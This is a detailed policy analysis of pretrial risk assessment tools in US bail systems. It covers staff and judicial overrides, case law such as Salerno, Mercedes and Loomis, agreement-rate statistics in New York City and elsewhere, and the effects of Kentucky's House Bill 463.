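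The paper concludes that officers picked out people who would benefit from stricter supervision. But the people officers chose for overrides were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, though more for violence. The analysis adjusts for measured differences. If unmeasured differences also lowered these people's risk of arrest, they might have been arrested less often under any level of supervision, which is close to what the federal study found.

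Even if supervision accounts for all of the Georgia estimate, the effect is too small to explain the error in the federal officers' predictions. About 62% of the Georgia parolees whose officers followed the tool were arrested again, so a fall of 8 percentage points is a reduction of about an eighth. If supervision had the same proportional effect in the federal system, the 7.6% in the table would have been just under 9% without it, still far below the 20.6% for people the tool itself had placed at that risk level.

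Other studies of overrides outside bail mostly also found that they reduced predictive accuracy. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, which Cohen and colleagues review, most overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy still fell. In an Ohio study of young offenders, accuracy fell too, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

### How far this carries over to bail

The federal officers' reasons resemble those given in bail cases. The most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, at 25%, followed by mental health at 14%. More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool had already scored, so officers were often counting the same fact twice, as can happen with drug history in Virginia. Officers cited location monitoring in about 9% of discretionary overrides, which suggests that some overrides were based more on the work a case would involve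 than on the risk.

Bail case managers also have less information than federal officers, who have a convicted person's full file. A case manager may have only a short jail interview, or none, which is some reason to expect their overrides to be less accurate. But the federal study measured only new arrests, over two years. Case managers are also trying to predict missed court dates, over a wait that averaged 106 days for supervised defendants in the Virginia experiment. Knowing that someone has no phone or nowhere to sleep tonight could be more useful for that than for predicting arrests over two years.

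Angelova and colleagues find that the aggravating factors case managers note in the mid-Atlantic city are particularly predictive of pretrial misconduct, which is some evidence that case managers in bail notice relevant facts. This doesn't test the overrides themselves, because a case manager can be right that a defendant poses more risk than the score indicates and still be wrong that the extra risk justifies detention. But it suggests that the facts in the report may be more useful to a judge than the recommendation attached to them.

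Banning staff overrides would probably not eliminate discretion. Cohen and colleagues want officers to override sparingly but advise against a ban, partly because officers might manipulate the scores instead. The case manager in Riley who played with the answers did so even in a state that permits overrides. A supervisor can check a formal override because it records who made it and why, but there is no such record when a case manager interprets "employed" generously.

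Kentucky has gone furthest in preventing hidden overrides, by having staff in state-run call centres score the PSA without an interview. Riley sees drawbacks in this approach, including closer surveillance of staff and less use of their judgement in unusual cases, where a tool built on typical defendants is likely to be weakest. She also suspects that it may only move the variation to a later stage, such as the reports that Kentucky's case managers write for the judge.

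## Why does the judge have the final say?

In the United States, before someone can be held until trial, a judge or another judicial officer, such as a magistrate, ordinarily has to decide whether to detain that particular person. A recommendation to detain does not keep anyone in jail until a judicial officer acts on it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro was one of its captains. A federal judge detained both men under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which allows courts to hold people charged with certain serious crimes because they are dangerous. The men argued that the Constitution forbids jailing people to prevent crimes they have not committed. The Court upheld the Act 6–3.

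The majority relied heavily on the Act's procedures. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. The judge must weigh factors listed in the Act and give written findings and reasons for detention. The defendant can appeal quickly. The Court called liberty "the norm" and detention before trial a "carefully limited exception".

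The Court considered only whether the Act could be valid in at least some cases, so it did not decide that every state must offer all of these safeguards. The case is also older than the risk assessment tools discussed here. But it is hard to see how a rule that automatically detained people based on a score could meet the standard the Court described, because a defendant can't cross-examine a points table and a total of 12 points is not a statement of reasons.

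Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought the government should not jail people for predicted crimes at all. That objection applies to a judge's prediction as much as to a tool's.

### Questions that a score does not answer

New Jersey's current bail law comes from the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014), which tells courts to rely mainly on release without money. It took effect in 2017. When a prosecutor asks for detention, the judge may consider:

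- the nature and circumstances of the offence
- the weight of the evidence
- the defendant's history and characteristics
- the danger the defendant would pose if released
- the risk that the defendant would obstruct the case, for example by threatening a witness
- the recommendation from pretrial services

New Jersey uses the PSA, which covers only part of this list. It has no item for the strength of the evidence or for threats to witnesses.

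The PSA estimates a risk, but a New Jersey judge must also decide whether any conditions of release would be enough to manage it. Text message reminders might be enough for a defendant who keeps forgetting court dates, but not for one with the same high score for missing court who has left the state to avoid a trial.

The gap is wider in New York. State law (New York State Senate, *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*) requires the judge to decide whether the defendant poses "a risk of flight to avoid prosecution". New York City's tool estimates the chance that someone will make every court date. People miss court because they are ill, confused or at work, which is not flight to avoid prosecution. A low score may therefore be a reason to send reminders without being much evidence that the defendant will flee.

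New York judges must also consider any available information on ten listed factors, and a risk score is not one of them. The factors include violations of protection orders, any history of using or possessing a gun and, where the judge can set money bail, what the defendant can afford.

### What a judge must do to depart from the recommendation

In 2011, *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, required judges to consider whether a defendant was a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial or likely to be a danger to the public. By 2014, the law also required them to consider the pretrial risk assessment. If a defendant poses a low risk, the judge "shall" order release on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge must also consider GPS monitoring.

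The duty to release a defendant depends on the risk the defendant poses, and the judge decides how great that risk is. The assessment is only something for the judge to consider. In practice, a judge could reject the recommendation with a few words to the officer on the phone.

The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2020) requires a judge whose release order goes against the tool's recommendation to explain why in the document that authorises the release. This applies when the judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining, and when the judge makes the recommended conditions stricter or more lenient. A separate provision, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons for every detention order, whether or not it follows the recommendation.

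Together, these provisions make it easiest for a judge to release someone on the recommended terms, because neither requires an explanation for doing so. If the tool recommends detention, the judge has to explain the decision in writing, whether it is to detain or release the person.

New Jersey's higher courts have enforced the rule. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the trial judge had rejected a recommendation to detain without giving written reasons, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for them. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, the defendant had low scores but a recommendation of detention. The trial judge seemed to have given weight to the scores, which did not account for the several years the defendant had spent in a juvenile facility. Someone in custody has few chances to miss court or be arrested, so a clean record from those years means less than it appears to. The Appellate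 Division also criticised the judge for not explaining the decision to reject the recommendation.

New York's bail statute does not require judges to consider a tool, so New York City's recommendation is advisory. Judges must explain every bail decision, aloud on the record or in writing, whether or not it matches a recommendation.

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, made this duty harder to satisfy in October 2025 with its ruling in *The People ex rel. Hannah Kon v. Lynelle Maginley-Liddie* (2025). Diego Guerra was waiting for a retrial after an appeal court had reversed his conviction, and the trial judge ordered him held in jail. According to the court's *Oral Argument Transcript* (2025), Guerra's lawyer said the judge had done so in a single "boilerplate" sentence. The New York Appellate Digest (2025) reports that the court ruled the judge had abused their discretion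 by making no individual finding on flight risk and giving no explanation.

The ruling requires judges to give "substantive reasoning", though they don't have to go through every factor. The case wasn't about a risk assessment tool, but a judge who said only "the tool recommends release with conditions" would probably not meet that standard.

| State | Must the judge consider the tool? | When must the judge give reasons? | In what form? |
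| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky | Yes | When departing from the recommendation | A few words to the officer |
| New Jersey | Yes | When departing from the recommendation, and for every detention order | In writing |
| New York | No | For every order | On the record or in writing |

If judges have to explain only their departures from the tool, agreeing with it is easier than disagreeing, even when they have no good reason to agree. New York's rule avoids this problem, but it requires judges to explain thousands of routine decisions, which encourages them to use stock phrases. After the ruling, the state's courts published a script, *Reasons for a Securing Order*, in which the judge selects one of two findings on flight risk and then picks from the list of factors. The script includes an instruction for judges to add their reasoning, but a busy judge could easily read out the standard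 wording and stop there.

### Can a judge detain someone because the tool recommended it?

The main bail ruling on the judge's final say is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also decided Hassan Travis's case.

Police suspected Travis of an armed robbery in Newark in which someone fired three shots at a victim. He had no convictions and no missed court dates, and the PSA gave him the lowest score, 1 out of 6, for both missing court and a new arrest. New Jersey's decision matrix still recommended detention, as it did for anyone charged with first-degree robbery, whatever their scores.

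Under a court rule at the time, such a recommendation could be enough evidence to justify detention. The trial judge gave six reasons for detaining Travis. Four came from the same charge: the recommendation, the seriousness of the charges, the motive to flee that serious charges create, and the danger shown by the violence of the offence. The other two were Travis's background and the evidence, which included fingerprints and an identification by the victim.

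The New Jersey Supreme Court changed the rule, holding that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself unless the charge is murder or carries a possible life sentence. New Jersey law presumes detention for those crimes and release for all others. The old rule could have allowed the matrix to reverse the presumption of release without a vote by the legislature.

The change was limited, since judges must still consider the recommendation and, in the court's words, "may rely heavily on it" as part of their overall analysis. They may also rely heavily on the seriousness of the charge, so a judge who cites both can still count the charge more than once. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2018) set out a procedure for defendants already in jail to ask for a new hearing, but only if the judge had given no reason for detention other than a charge-based recommendation.

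The best-known American ruling on risk scores is about sentencing, not bail. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A judge had refused him probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history, and his high risk scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process.

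The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must include written warnings, for example that the score describes groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.

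Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Two years later, New Jersey's court used the opposite language about bail, allowing heavy reliance on a recommendation.

There are good reasons to treat bail differently from sentencing. The Wisconsin court thought risk scores were a poor fit for deciding the length of a sentence because sentences also serve to punish and deter. Bail is not supposed to do either, and a bail judge mostly has to assess risk. Secrecy is also less of a problem because the PSA's points are public and a defence lawyer can add them up.

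The warning about groups applies to bail. A defendant with a score of 6 belongs to a group whose members often miss court, but may not miss it. This supports giving the judge the final say less than it first appears, because a judge who thinks that "people with this kind of record usually run" is also generalising from a group, and probably hasn't counted how often that was true.

It is also hard to check whether a judge has obeyed the Wisconsin limits. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. But a judge may not know how much a number influenced him. The law professor Christopher Slobogin says in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely, regardless of the ruling.

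### What the judge can add

Final authority lets the judge correct the tool. In Jonathan Mercedes's case, for example, the judge found a mistake in the score and then made other mistakes himself.

Mercedes faced charges over a road-rage shooting and over 349 bags of heroin that police found in a car. Pretrial services scored him separately for each set of charges. For the shooting, he scored 4 out of 6 on both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. For the heroin, he scored 5 on missing court and 6 on a new arrest, because staff had recorded the shooting charge as pending at the time of the drug offence.

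The trial judge doubted this, since police had not arrested Mercedes for the shooting until the day they found the heroin. He said he would "look behind the numbers", concluded that without the pending charge the tool would have recommended release, and ordered release on both sets of charges with regular monitoring. The Supreme Court agreed that the pending charge was an error. It suggested that the error may have come from the paperwork, which gave an arrest date four days too late.

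But the Supreme Court found fault with the rest of the judge's analysis. He had treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day. He had also discounted the drug evidence because he doubted an informant, though courts normally leave questions about an informant's credibility until later. And he seemed to give little weight to the nine times Mercedes had missed court. The Supreme Court told him to decide again.

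A judge can see details of a defendant's missed court dates that the score leaves out. Eight of Mercedes's nine missed dates were more than two years old, and the PSA adds 1 point for older missed dates however many there are, so Mercedes got the same point for those eight as someone with only one. A judge who noticed the pattern would have had a legitimate reason for a harsh override, but this judge had the list in front of him and leaned toward leniency.

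Accountability is another argument for leaving the decision to a judge. Case managers sometimes recommend detention to protect themselves and expect the judge to correct them. If the judge could defer to the tool, nobody would have to justify jailing a particular person. A judge has to sign the order, and a higher court can reverse it if the judge relied on something irrelevant or ignored something important.

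Appeals are slow, however. Travis's hearing was in June 2017. He had pleaded guilty by the time the Supreme Court ruled in May 2018, so the court dismissed his appeal without deciding whether the judge should have detained him. Mercedes won at his hearing in August 2017, but the courts put his release on hold while the state appealed, and it was still on hold more than eight months later. Most cases involving minor crimes would end before an appeal could help the defendant.

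The defendant's right to be heard is the argument for giving the judge the final say that is closest to *Salerno*. A defendant can tell a judge that he missed a court date because he was in the hospital, or that a conviction on his record belongs to a cousin with the same name. The tool can't take this into account unless someone changes the inputs.

### Does a five-minute hearing provide any of this?

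In the mid-Atlantic city studied by Angelova and colleagues, judges usually decide before the hearing, and the prosecutor almost never attends it. If staff there wrongly recorded a pending charge, as happened to Mercedes, probably no one would notice. Mercedes had a lawyer, who told the judge that the scores were "almost like double-dipping".

*Salerno* describes safeguards that apply when the government asks a federal court to detain someone outright, so they don't cover these hearings either. A judge in the mid-Atlantic city can set money bail in a few minutes, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail, just as if the judge had ordered detention.

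A short hearing can still be useful. The committee behind New Jersey's old court rule wanted to avoid long detention hearings. When the Supreme Court dropped the part about recommendations, it noted that hearings had not taken much court time and that judges were still setting out the facts and making adequate findings. In 2017, New Jersey judges held 14,016 of these hearings and refused detention in 43%. These figures don't show how often judges disagreed with the tool, but they suggest that judges were not simply approving prosecutors' requests.

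In New Jersey, two sides argue about the defendant and the judge must write down the result. The mid-Atlantic city mostly lacks both safeguards, which matter more than the length of the hearing. Without them, the judge's final authority is mainly the power to react to a report, and the judge has little more information than the case manager who wrote it.

New Jersey's hearings cover only some defendants, because the prosecutor decides whether to ask for one. Prosecutors requested hearings for 19,366 of the 44,319 people charged on warrants in 2017, and later withdrew or lost some of those requests before a hearing. The New Jersey Appellate Division describes a robbery defendant, Donovan White, who scored 5 out of 6 on both scales and received a recommendation against release. The prosecutor did not ask for detention, and the judge released him.

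### Are judges gaining or losing discretion?

New York has given judges more discretion in one respect. The New York Laws (2021) required them to choose the "least restrictive alternative" that would reasonably bring the defendant back to court. The later text drops that phrase and has them consider what "kind and degree of control or restriction" is necessary. The 2025 ruling narrows judges' discretion, but it limits how they explain their decisions more than what they can decide.

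New Jersey's legislature has narrowed judges' discretion indirectly, by dictating some of the recommendations they receive. When the state Supreme Court decided *Mercedes*, Justice Barry Albin pointed out that judges would still have to explain themselves whenever they released someone against a charge-based recommendation, even for crimes where the law presumes release. He hoped the court would revise the matrix. Legislators instead wrote this kind of recommendation into law for certain firearm offences. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Directive #08-22* (2022), pretrial services must now recommend against release in these cases. A judge can still release these defendants but has to explain why, even if their scores are as low as Travis's.

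Kentucky legislators have proposed a much larger change. A bill from the Kentucky Legislature (2025), drafted for the 2026 session, would restrict money bail and have pretrial services use a tool to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk. A similar Kentucky Legislature bill for the 2025 session shows what this would mean for judges. Existing law lets a judge who disagrees with a "moderate" rating decide that the defendant is high risk. The earlier bill would have deleted the sentence that tells the court to consider the assessment, and made the pretrial services rating determine whether the rules for low- and moderate-risk defendants applied.

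## How often do judges follow the recommendation?

Researchers usually study judges' overrides by measuring the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation influenced the judge. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), published by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College, measured this rate for 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

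The city's tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of these cases and recommended against it in 9%. In about 4% it told the judge to "consider all options", which fits any decision, so the agreement rate leaves those cases out. Judges granted release on recognizance in 63% of all cases. The charge made a large difference:

| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it, all cases | Judges granted it when the tool recommended it | Judges granted it when the tool recommended against it |
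| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 25% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 11% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 4% |

Judges followed 83% of recommendations to release in misdemeanour cases but only 30% in violent felony cases. They followed 96% of recommendations against release on recognizance in violent felony cases.

Only release on recognizance counts as following a recommendation for it, while supervised release, money bail and detention all count as following a recommendation against it, so the second kind of agreement is less demanding. When the recommendation is against release on recognizance, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency tells judges to consider supervised release "or other appropriate conditions", but a judge who orders detention still counts as agreeing.

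The strict definition of agreement also lowers the rate for violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance. Judges followed that recommendation 30% of the time, chose supervised release 29% of the time, and chose money bail or detention 41% of the time. Under supervised release, staff keep in contact with the defendant and offer referrals to services, and no money is required. Counting supervised release as agreement would raise the rate to 59%.

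Judges also followed the recommendation far more often for some violent felonies than for others. When the tool recommended release on recognizance, they granted it in 48% of assault cases and 11% of firearm and weapons cases.

Even among people with the same recommendation, judges were more likely to release those with higher scores, which indicate a lower risk of missing court. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it to 39% of people with a perfect score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. So judges require a much lower risk than the tool's cutoff before they release someone charged with a violent felony.

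### Differences between boroughs

Judges in New York City's five boroughs use the same tool and apply the same state law, but they differed in how often they followed release recommendations in non-violent felonies. They did so in 72% of cases in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn, and between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felonies, the rates were low in every borough, from 27% to 33%.

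In non-violent felony and misdemeanour cases, Bronx judges released more people on recognizance than judges in other boroughs did, whatever the tool recommended. Their greater agreement with recommendations for release therefore doesn't show that they trust the tool more. They were also the most likely to reject recommendations against release on recognizance, following them in 67% of non-violent felonies, compared with 91% to 97% in the other boroughs, and in only half of misdemeanours.

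Raw agreement rates also don't account for differences between the people charged in each borough. Manhattan judges had the lowest or second-lowest agreement with release recommendations for all three kinds of charge, but people charged in Manhattan were more likely to have past convictions, open cases and past warrants. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, Staten Island judges had the lowest agreement. Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a release recommendation, and Brooklyn judges were 9 points more likely.

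Each borough also has its own district attorney, and older research suggests that prosecutors' bail requests strongly influence judges. Some of the difference between boroughs may therefore come from prosecutors, but the study wasn't designed to separate their influence from that of judges. Individual judges also differ. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges follow release recommendations less than 40% of the time and 22% follow them more than 70% of the time.

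Agreement can also change while the tool stays the same. In Queens, judges followed 38% of release recommendations in violent felony cases in 2021 and 27% in 2023. In non-violent felony cases, the rate fell from 50% to 40%. On Staten Island, the rate in violent felony cases rose from 26% to 35% over the same period.

The shift in Queens continued. Judges there granted release on recognizance in 30% of all violent felonies in 2021 and 19% in 2024, according to a later study from the same research centre, reported in Powelson's *Bail rates rose steeply in Queens, report finds*. The centre's director, Michael Rempel, said the researchers had not worked out why the rate had fallen.

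### A county where judges were more lenient than the staff

Bechtel and colleagues found the opposite kind of disagreement in the large southeastern county whose pretrial staff recommended detention in 78% of cases. The county had recently adopted the PSA, and the study covers 8,486 people booked into its jail in 2017 and 2018. The study's recommendations are from the staff rather than the tool, because the county's decision matrix never recommends detention.

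| | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff recommended release | 1,515 | 352 | 1,867 |
| Staff recommended detention | 3,635 | 2,984 | 6,619 |
| Total | 5,150 | 3,336 | 8,486 |

Judges and staff agreed in 4,499 cases (53%). Judges detained 39% of defendants, half as many as the staff recommended. In 91% of disagreements, the judge released someone the staff had recommended detaining.

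Copp, Casey, Blomberg and Pesta (2022) studied another large southeastern district, which used Virginia's tool, the VPRAI. According to Bechtel and colleagues' summary, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in less than half of cases. That is close to the 53% in the PSA county, but agreement rates don't show the direction of the disagreements. Judges in the PSA county were rejecting advice to detain, whereas these judges tended to respond to advice to release with something harsher, often money bail or stricter conditions.

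### How much agreement would chance produce?

Judges and staff in the PSA county would have agreed in some cases even if they had never communicated, so the 53% agreement rate doesn't show that judges followed the staff's advice about half the time.

Staff recommended detention for 78% of defendants, and judges detained 39%. If there were no connection between which defendants each of them chose, they would still agree on detention in about 30.4% of cases (0.78 × 0.39) and on release in about 13.4% (0.22 × 0.61), for a total of about 44%. The actual agreement rate is only 9 percentage points higher.

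A statistic called Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It divides the excess over chance by the largest excess that would be possible:

(0.53 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.16

This is low, but kappa somewhat understates the agreement here because staff recommended detention twice as often as judges ordered it. Even if judges had detained only people whom staff recommended detaining, the two would have agreed in just 61% of cases. The actual agreement rate is about halfway between that maximum and the rate expected by chance. Judges detained 45% of the people whom staff recommended detaining and 19% of those whom staff recommended releasing, so their decisions were clearly related to the recommendations.

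The relationship between the staff's recommendations and judges' decisions could exist because judges listened to the staff or because both reacted to the same facts. The county's figures suggest that the shared facts explain most of it.

Judges detained 14% of people with the lowest PSA score for risk of a new arrest and 71% of people with the highest. Staff recommended detention for 53% and 92% of the same two groups. Because both were harsher towards people with higher scores, they would agree more often than chance even if neither influenced the other. If staff and judges had made unrelated decisions within each of the six score levels, they would have agreed in about 50% of cases. The scores therefore account for roughly 6 of the 9 percentage points by which agreement exceeded chance. The remaining 3 could come from judges following the staff's advice, or from both responding to other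 facts, such as the charge.

A high agreement rate can be no higher than chance would produce. Among the 361 people with the top score for a new arrest, judges and staff agreed in 67% of cases, the highest rate for any level of that score. But staff recommended detaining nearly all of these people and judges detained most of them, so their decisions would have matched in 68% of cases even if made independently.

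In New York, too, judges who ignored the tool would have appeared to follow it often. If they had granted release on recognizance in 78% of misdemeanour cases without looking at the recommendation, they would have "followed" 78% of the recommendations for it. The actual figure is 83%. For violent felonies, the figure would have been 25% if judges had ignored the tool, and it was actually 30%. Most of the gap between 83% and 30% therefore exists because judges release people charged with misdemeanours far more often than people charged with violent felonies, with or without a recommendation.

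Judges' decisions in New York do correlate with the tool's recommendations. In misdemeanour cases, judges granted release on recognizance to 83% of the people the tool recommended for it and 25% of the people it recommended against. But the tool counts missed court dates, convictions and open cases, which a judge can read in the criminal record, so judges who never looked at the score could easily produce a similar gap.

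### Do judges look at the recommendation at all?

Goh and colleagues note that they had data on what the tool recommended and what the judge decided, but not on whether the judge considered the recommendation. A judge who agreed with it may have reached the same answer independently, and one who disagreed may never have read it. The researchers suggest observing courts or surveying judges to find out.

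Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey of 171 judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 places that use the PSA, in which 80% of the judges said the tool "always" or "often" informs their decisions. Judges may overstate this because they know they are supposed to consider the tool. Even if their answers are accurate, they could still often reject the recommendation after considering it.

The agreement rate can miss a recommendation's influence. Suppose a judge who would normally set money bail of $20,000 sees a recommendation to release the defendant and sets $2,000 instead. The recommendation may have got the defendant out of jail, but the case counts as disagreement. The rate also counts a case as agreement when the judge already planned to release the defendant and the recommendation changed nothing.

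To measure the recommendation's influence, researchers need to know what judges would have done without it. New York came close to providing that comparison in 2020. *One Year Later* (Rempel and Weill, 2021) reports that the courts stopped using the tool in mid-March because of the pandemic and brought it back at the end of September. Between late July and September, without the tool, judges granted release on recognizance in 23% of violent felonies, 55% of non-violent felonies and 86% of misdemeanours. In the last three months of the year, with the tool available again in most of the city, the figures were 27%, 60% and 87%.

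These increases are small, and the tool may not have caused them. Judges' use of bail had swung sharply during the year and was already falling from a summer peak. Still, if the recommendation had a large effect, more would probably have changed when a tool that recommends release for most people came back.

### Why rates differ between places

Some of the difference comes from what the tool recommends. In November 2019, New York replaced its old tool with one that was far more favourable to release. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) compares the two on the same past cases. The old tool had recommended release on recognizance for 34.8% of people, and the new one would have recommended it for 88.4%. Recommendations against it would have fallen from 46.4% to 7.2% of people.

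Judges granted release on recognizance at similar rates under the old and new tools, although the new tool recommended it far more often. In 2016, the old tool recommended it in 32% of cases, while judges granted it in 67% of cases that continued past arraignment (Fox, Koppel and Solomon, *Understanding the Past, Imagining the Future*, 2018). In 2021–2023, the new tool recommended it in 88% and judges granted it in 63%. Judges thus went from being much more lenient than the tool to being much harsher.

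The two periods are not fully comparable, because a state law that took effect in January 2020 ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. But Rempel and Weill find much the same thing over a shorter period. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of people released on recognizance stayed at 89% for misdemeanours and rose from 34.0% to 34.7% for violent felonies. It rose substantially only for non-violent felonies, from 51% to 67%, and judges could no longer set money bail in most of those cases.

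It is risky to grade judges by their agreement rate, because a city could raise the rate by changing the recommendations to match what judges already do. New York's designers instead set out to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the projected number of missed court dates. This made disagreement more likely in cases where judges were used to setting bail.

The agreement rate also depends on the mix of charges. A court with many gun cases will probably have a lower rate than one that mostly handles misdemeanours, even if its judges view the tool the same way. New York's overall rate would fall if police arrested fewer people for minor offences, or released more of them with a ticket to come to court later. In 2022, police issued these tickets to 24% of people charged with misdemeanours or the lowest class of felony. The tool doesn't score people released this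 way, so they are missing from Goh and colleagues' figures.

Judges' attitudes to serious charges can also shift. Peterson found that judges followed 44% of the new tool's release recommendations in violent felonies during its first four months. By the last three months of 2020, the rate was 33%. Rempel and Weill suggest several possible causes, including the move to video hearings and news stories that wrongly blamed the new bail law for a rise in shootings. They found that changes in defendants' charges and criminal records could not explain the increased use of bail in the second half of 2020.

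Whether a judge who rejects a recommendation is also rejecting the tool depends on whether the recommendation came from the tool or from staff. New York's comes from a fixed formula, so a judge who departs from it is departing from the tool. In the southeastern county, a judge who released someone against the staff's advice was often moving closer to the tool, since the matrix never recommends detention.

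## What happened when Kentucky recommended release for most defendants?

Kentucky is a better comparison than New York City's months without a tool. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for most defendants. Judges could already hear each defendant's risk level, and the formula behind the risk levels stayed the same, so a change in the tool's predictions cannot explain a change in judges' decisions.

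### What House Bill 463 changed

The recommendation was a small part of House Bill 463, a law of about 150 pages meant to cut prison costs. The bill's sponsors wrote that Kentucky's inmate population had grown by 45% since 2000, compared with 13% for state prisons nationally. They expected gross savings of $422 million over ten years. Their statement appeared alongside Preston's *Changes in Criminal Law or Criminal Procedure in HB 463* (2011), a guide for defence lawyers by the state's deputy public advocate. The Kentucky General Assembly's official record, *House Bill 463*, shows that the bill passed the House 97–2 and the Senate 38–0 less than three weeks after it was introduced.

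The law required case managers to tell the judge a defendant's risk level when they phoned. Reporting it had been optional. The call also now included a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money up front. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Preston called the mandatory use of a tool the most significant advance in the bail provisions. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (2011), a blog post on the new law, argues that courts should not be able to detain people based on "a personal opinion". But judges could still do roughly that by telling the case manager "flight risk", which overrode the recommendation.

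Other provisions affected who went to jail and for how long. Police had to issue citations for many misdemeanours instead of making arrests. Defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay earned a $100-a-day credit towards their bail, unless the judge found them to be a flight risk or a danger to others.

The credit of $100 for each day in jail is slow to cover bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The credit would have taken 75 days to cover his bail.

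### Kentucky's points table

The state's pretrial agency built the tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, from its own court records. Albright reproduces the version that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| Warrant for missing court, or a past missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
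| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Past missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past violent conviction | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 to 24 is high. Judges heard the level but not the total.

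A pending case counts for far more than any other factor in the table. It alone makes a defendant moderate risk. The other 11 factors add up to only 17 points, so a defendant without a pending case could be high risk only if nearly all of them applied.

A defendant with a pending case, a past felony conviction, a past misdemeanour conviction and a missed court date scored 12 points, which is moderate risk, so the law recommended release without money bail. If staff could not verify the defendant's address, the score rose to 14 and the law no longer recommended this. Staff counted an address as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's mobile phone, confirmed it.

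The tool rated 90% of cases low or moderate risk, so the law recommended release without money bail for those defendants. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32% of cases.

### Many more people avoided money bail, but few more left jail

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson used data on more than one million Kentucky criminal cases to study how the law that made risk assessment mandatory affected bail decisions, releases, missed court dates and new crime.

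In the months after Kentucky's law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study reported by The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared, leaving less than 6.5 points.

Stevenson describes a significant change in how judges set bail but "only a small increase in pretrial release". Many of the defendants who benefited would probably have paid their bail anyway. For example, if 13 more defendants in every 100 were released without money bail, but 10 of them would have paid it, only 3 more people would leave jail. The other 10 would keep their money.

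Kentucky's procedures also make the first bail decision a poor guide to who stays in jail. If a defendant has not posted bail within 24 hours, the case manager tells the court, and the judge can ease the terms. Some defendants who were first given money bail were therefore released after this review, both before and after the law. Defendants given bail without money may also stay in jail. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes surety bonds, which require no payment but let the defendant leave only after another person, usually a property owner, has signed.

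After the law, Kentucky released slightly more defendants, and missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose somewhat. This is what one would expect if judges had simply become more lenient. Supporters of risk assessment tools had hoped that choosing better whom to release would allow many more releases without harming public safety. The extra misconduct may have come from people who would otherwise have been in jail, from people who would have paid bail under the old rules and now had no money to lose by missing court, or both.

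Whether the law was worthwhile despite that result depends on how much a missed court date matters compared with a week in jail for someone who has not been convicted. But the result weakens the claim that using a tool makes this trade-off unnecessary. Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

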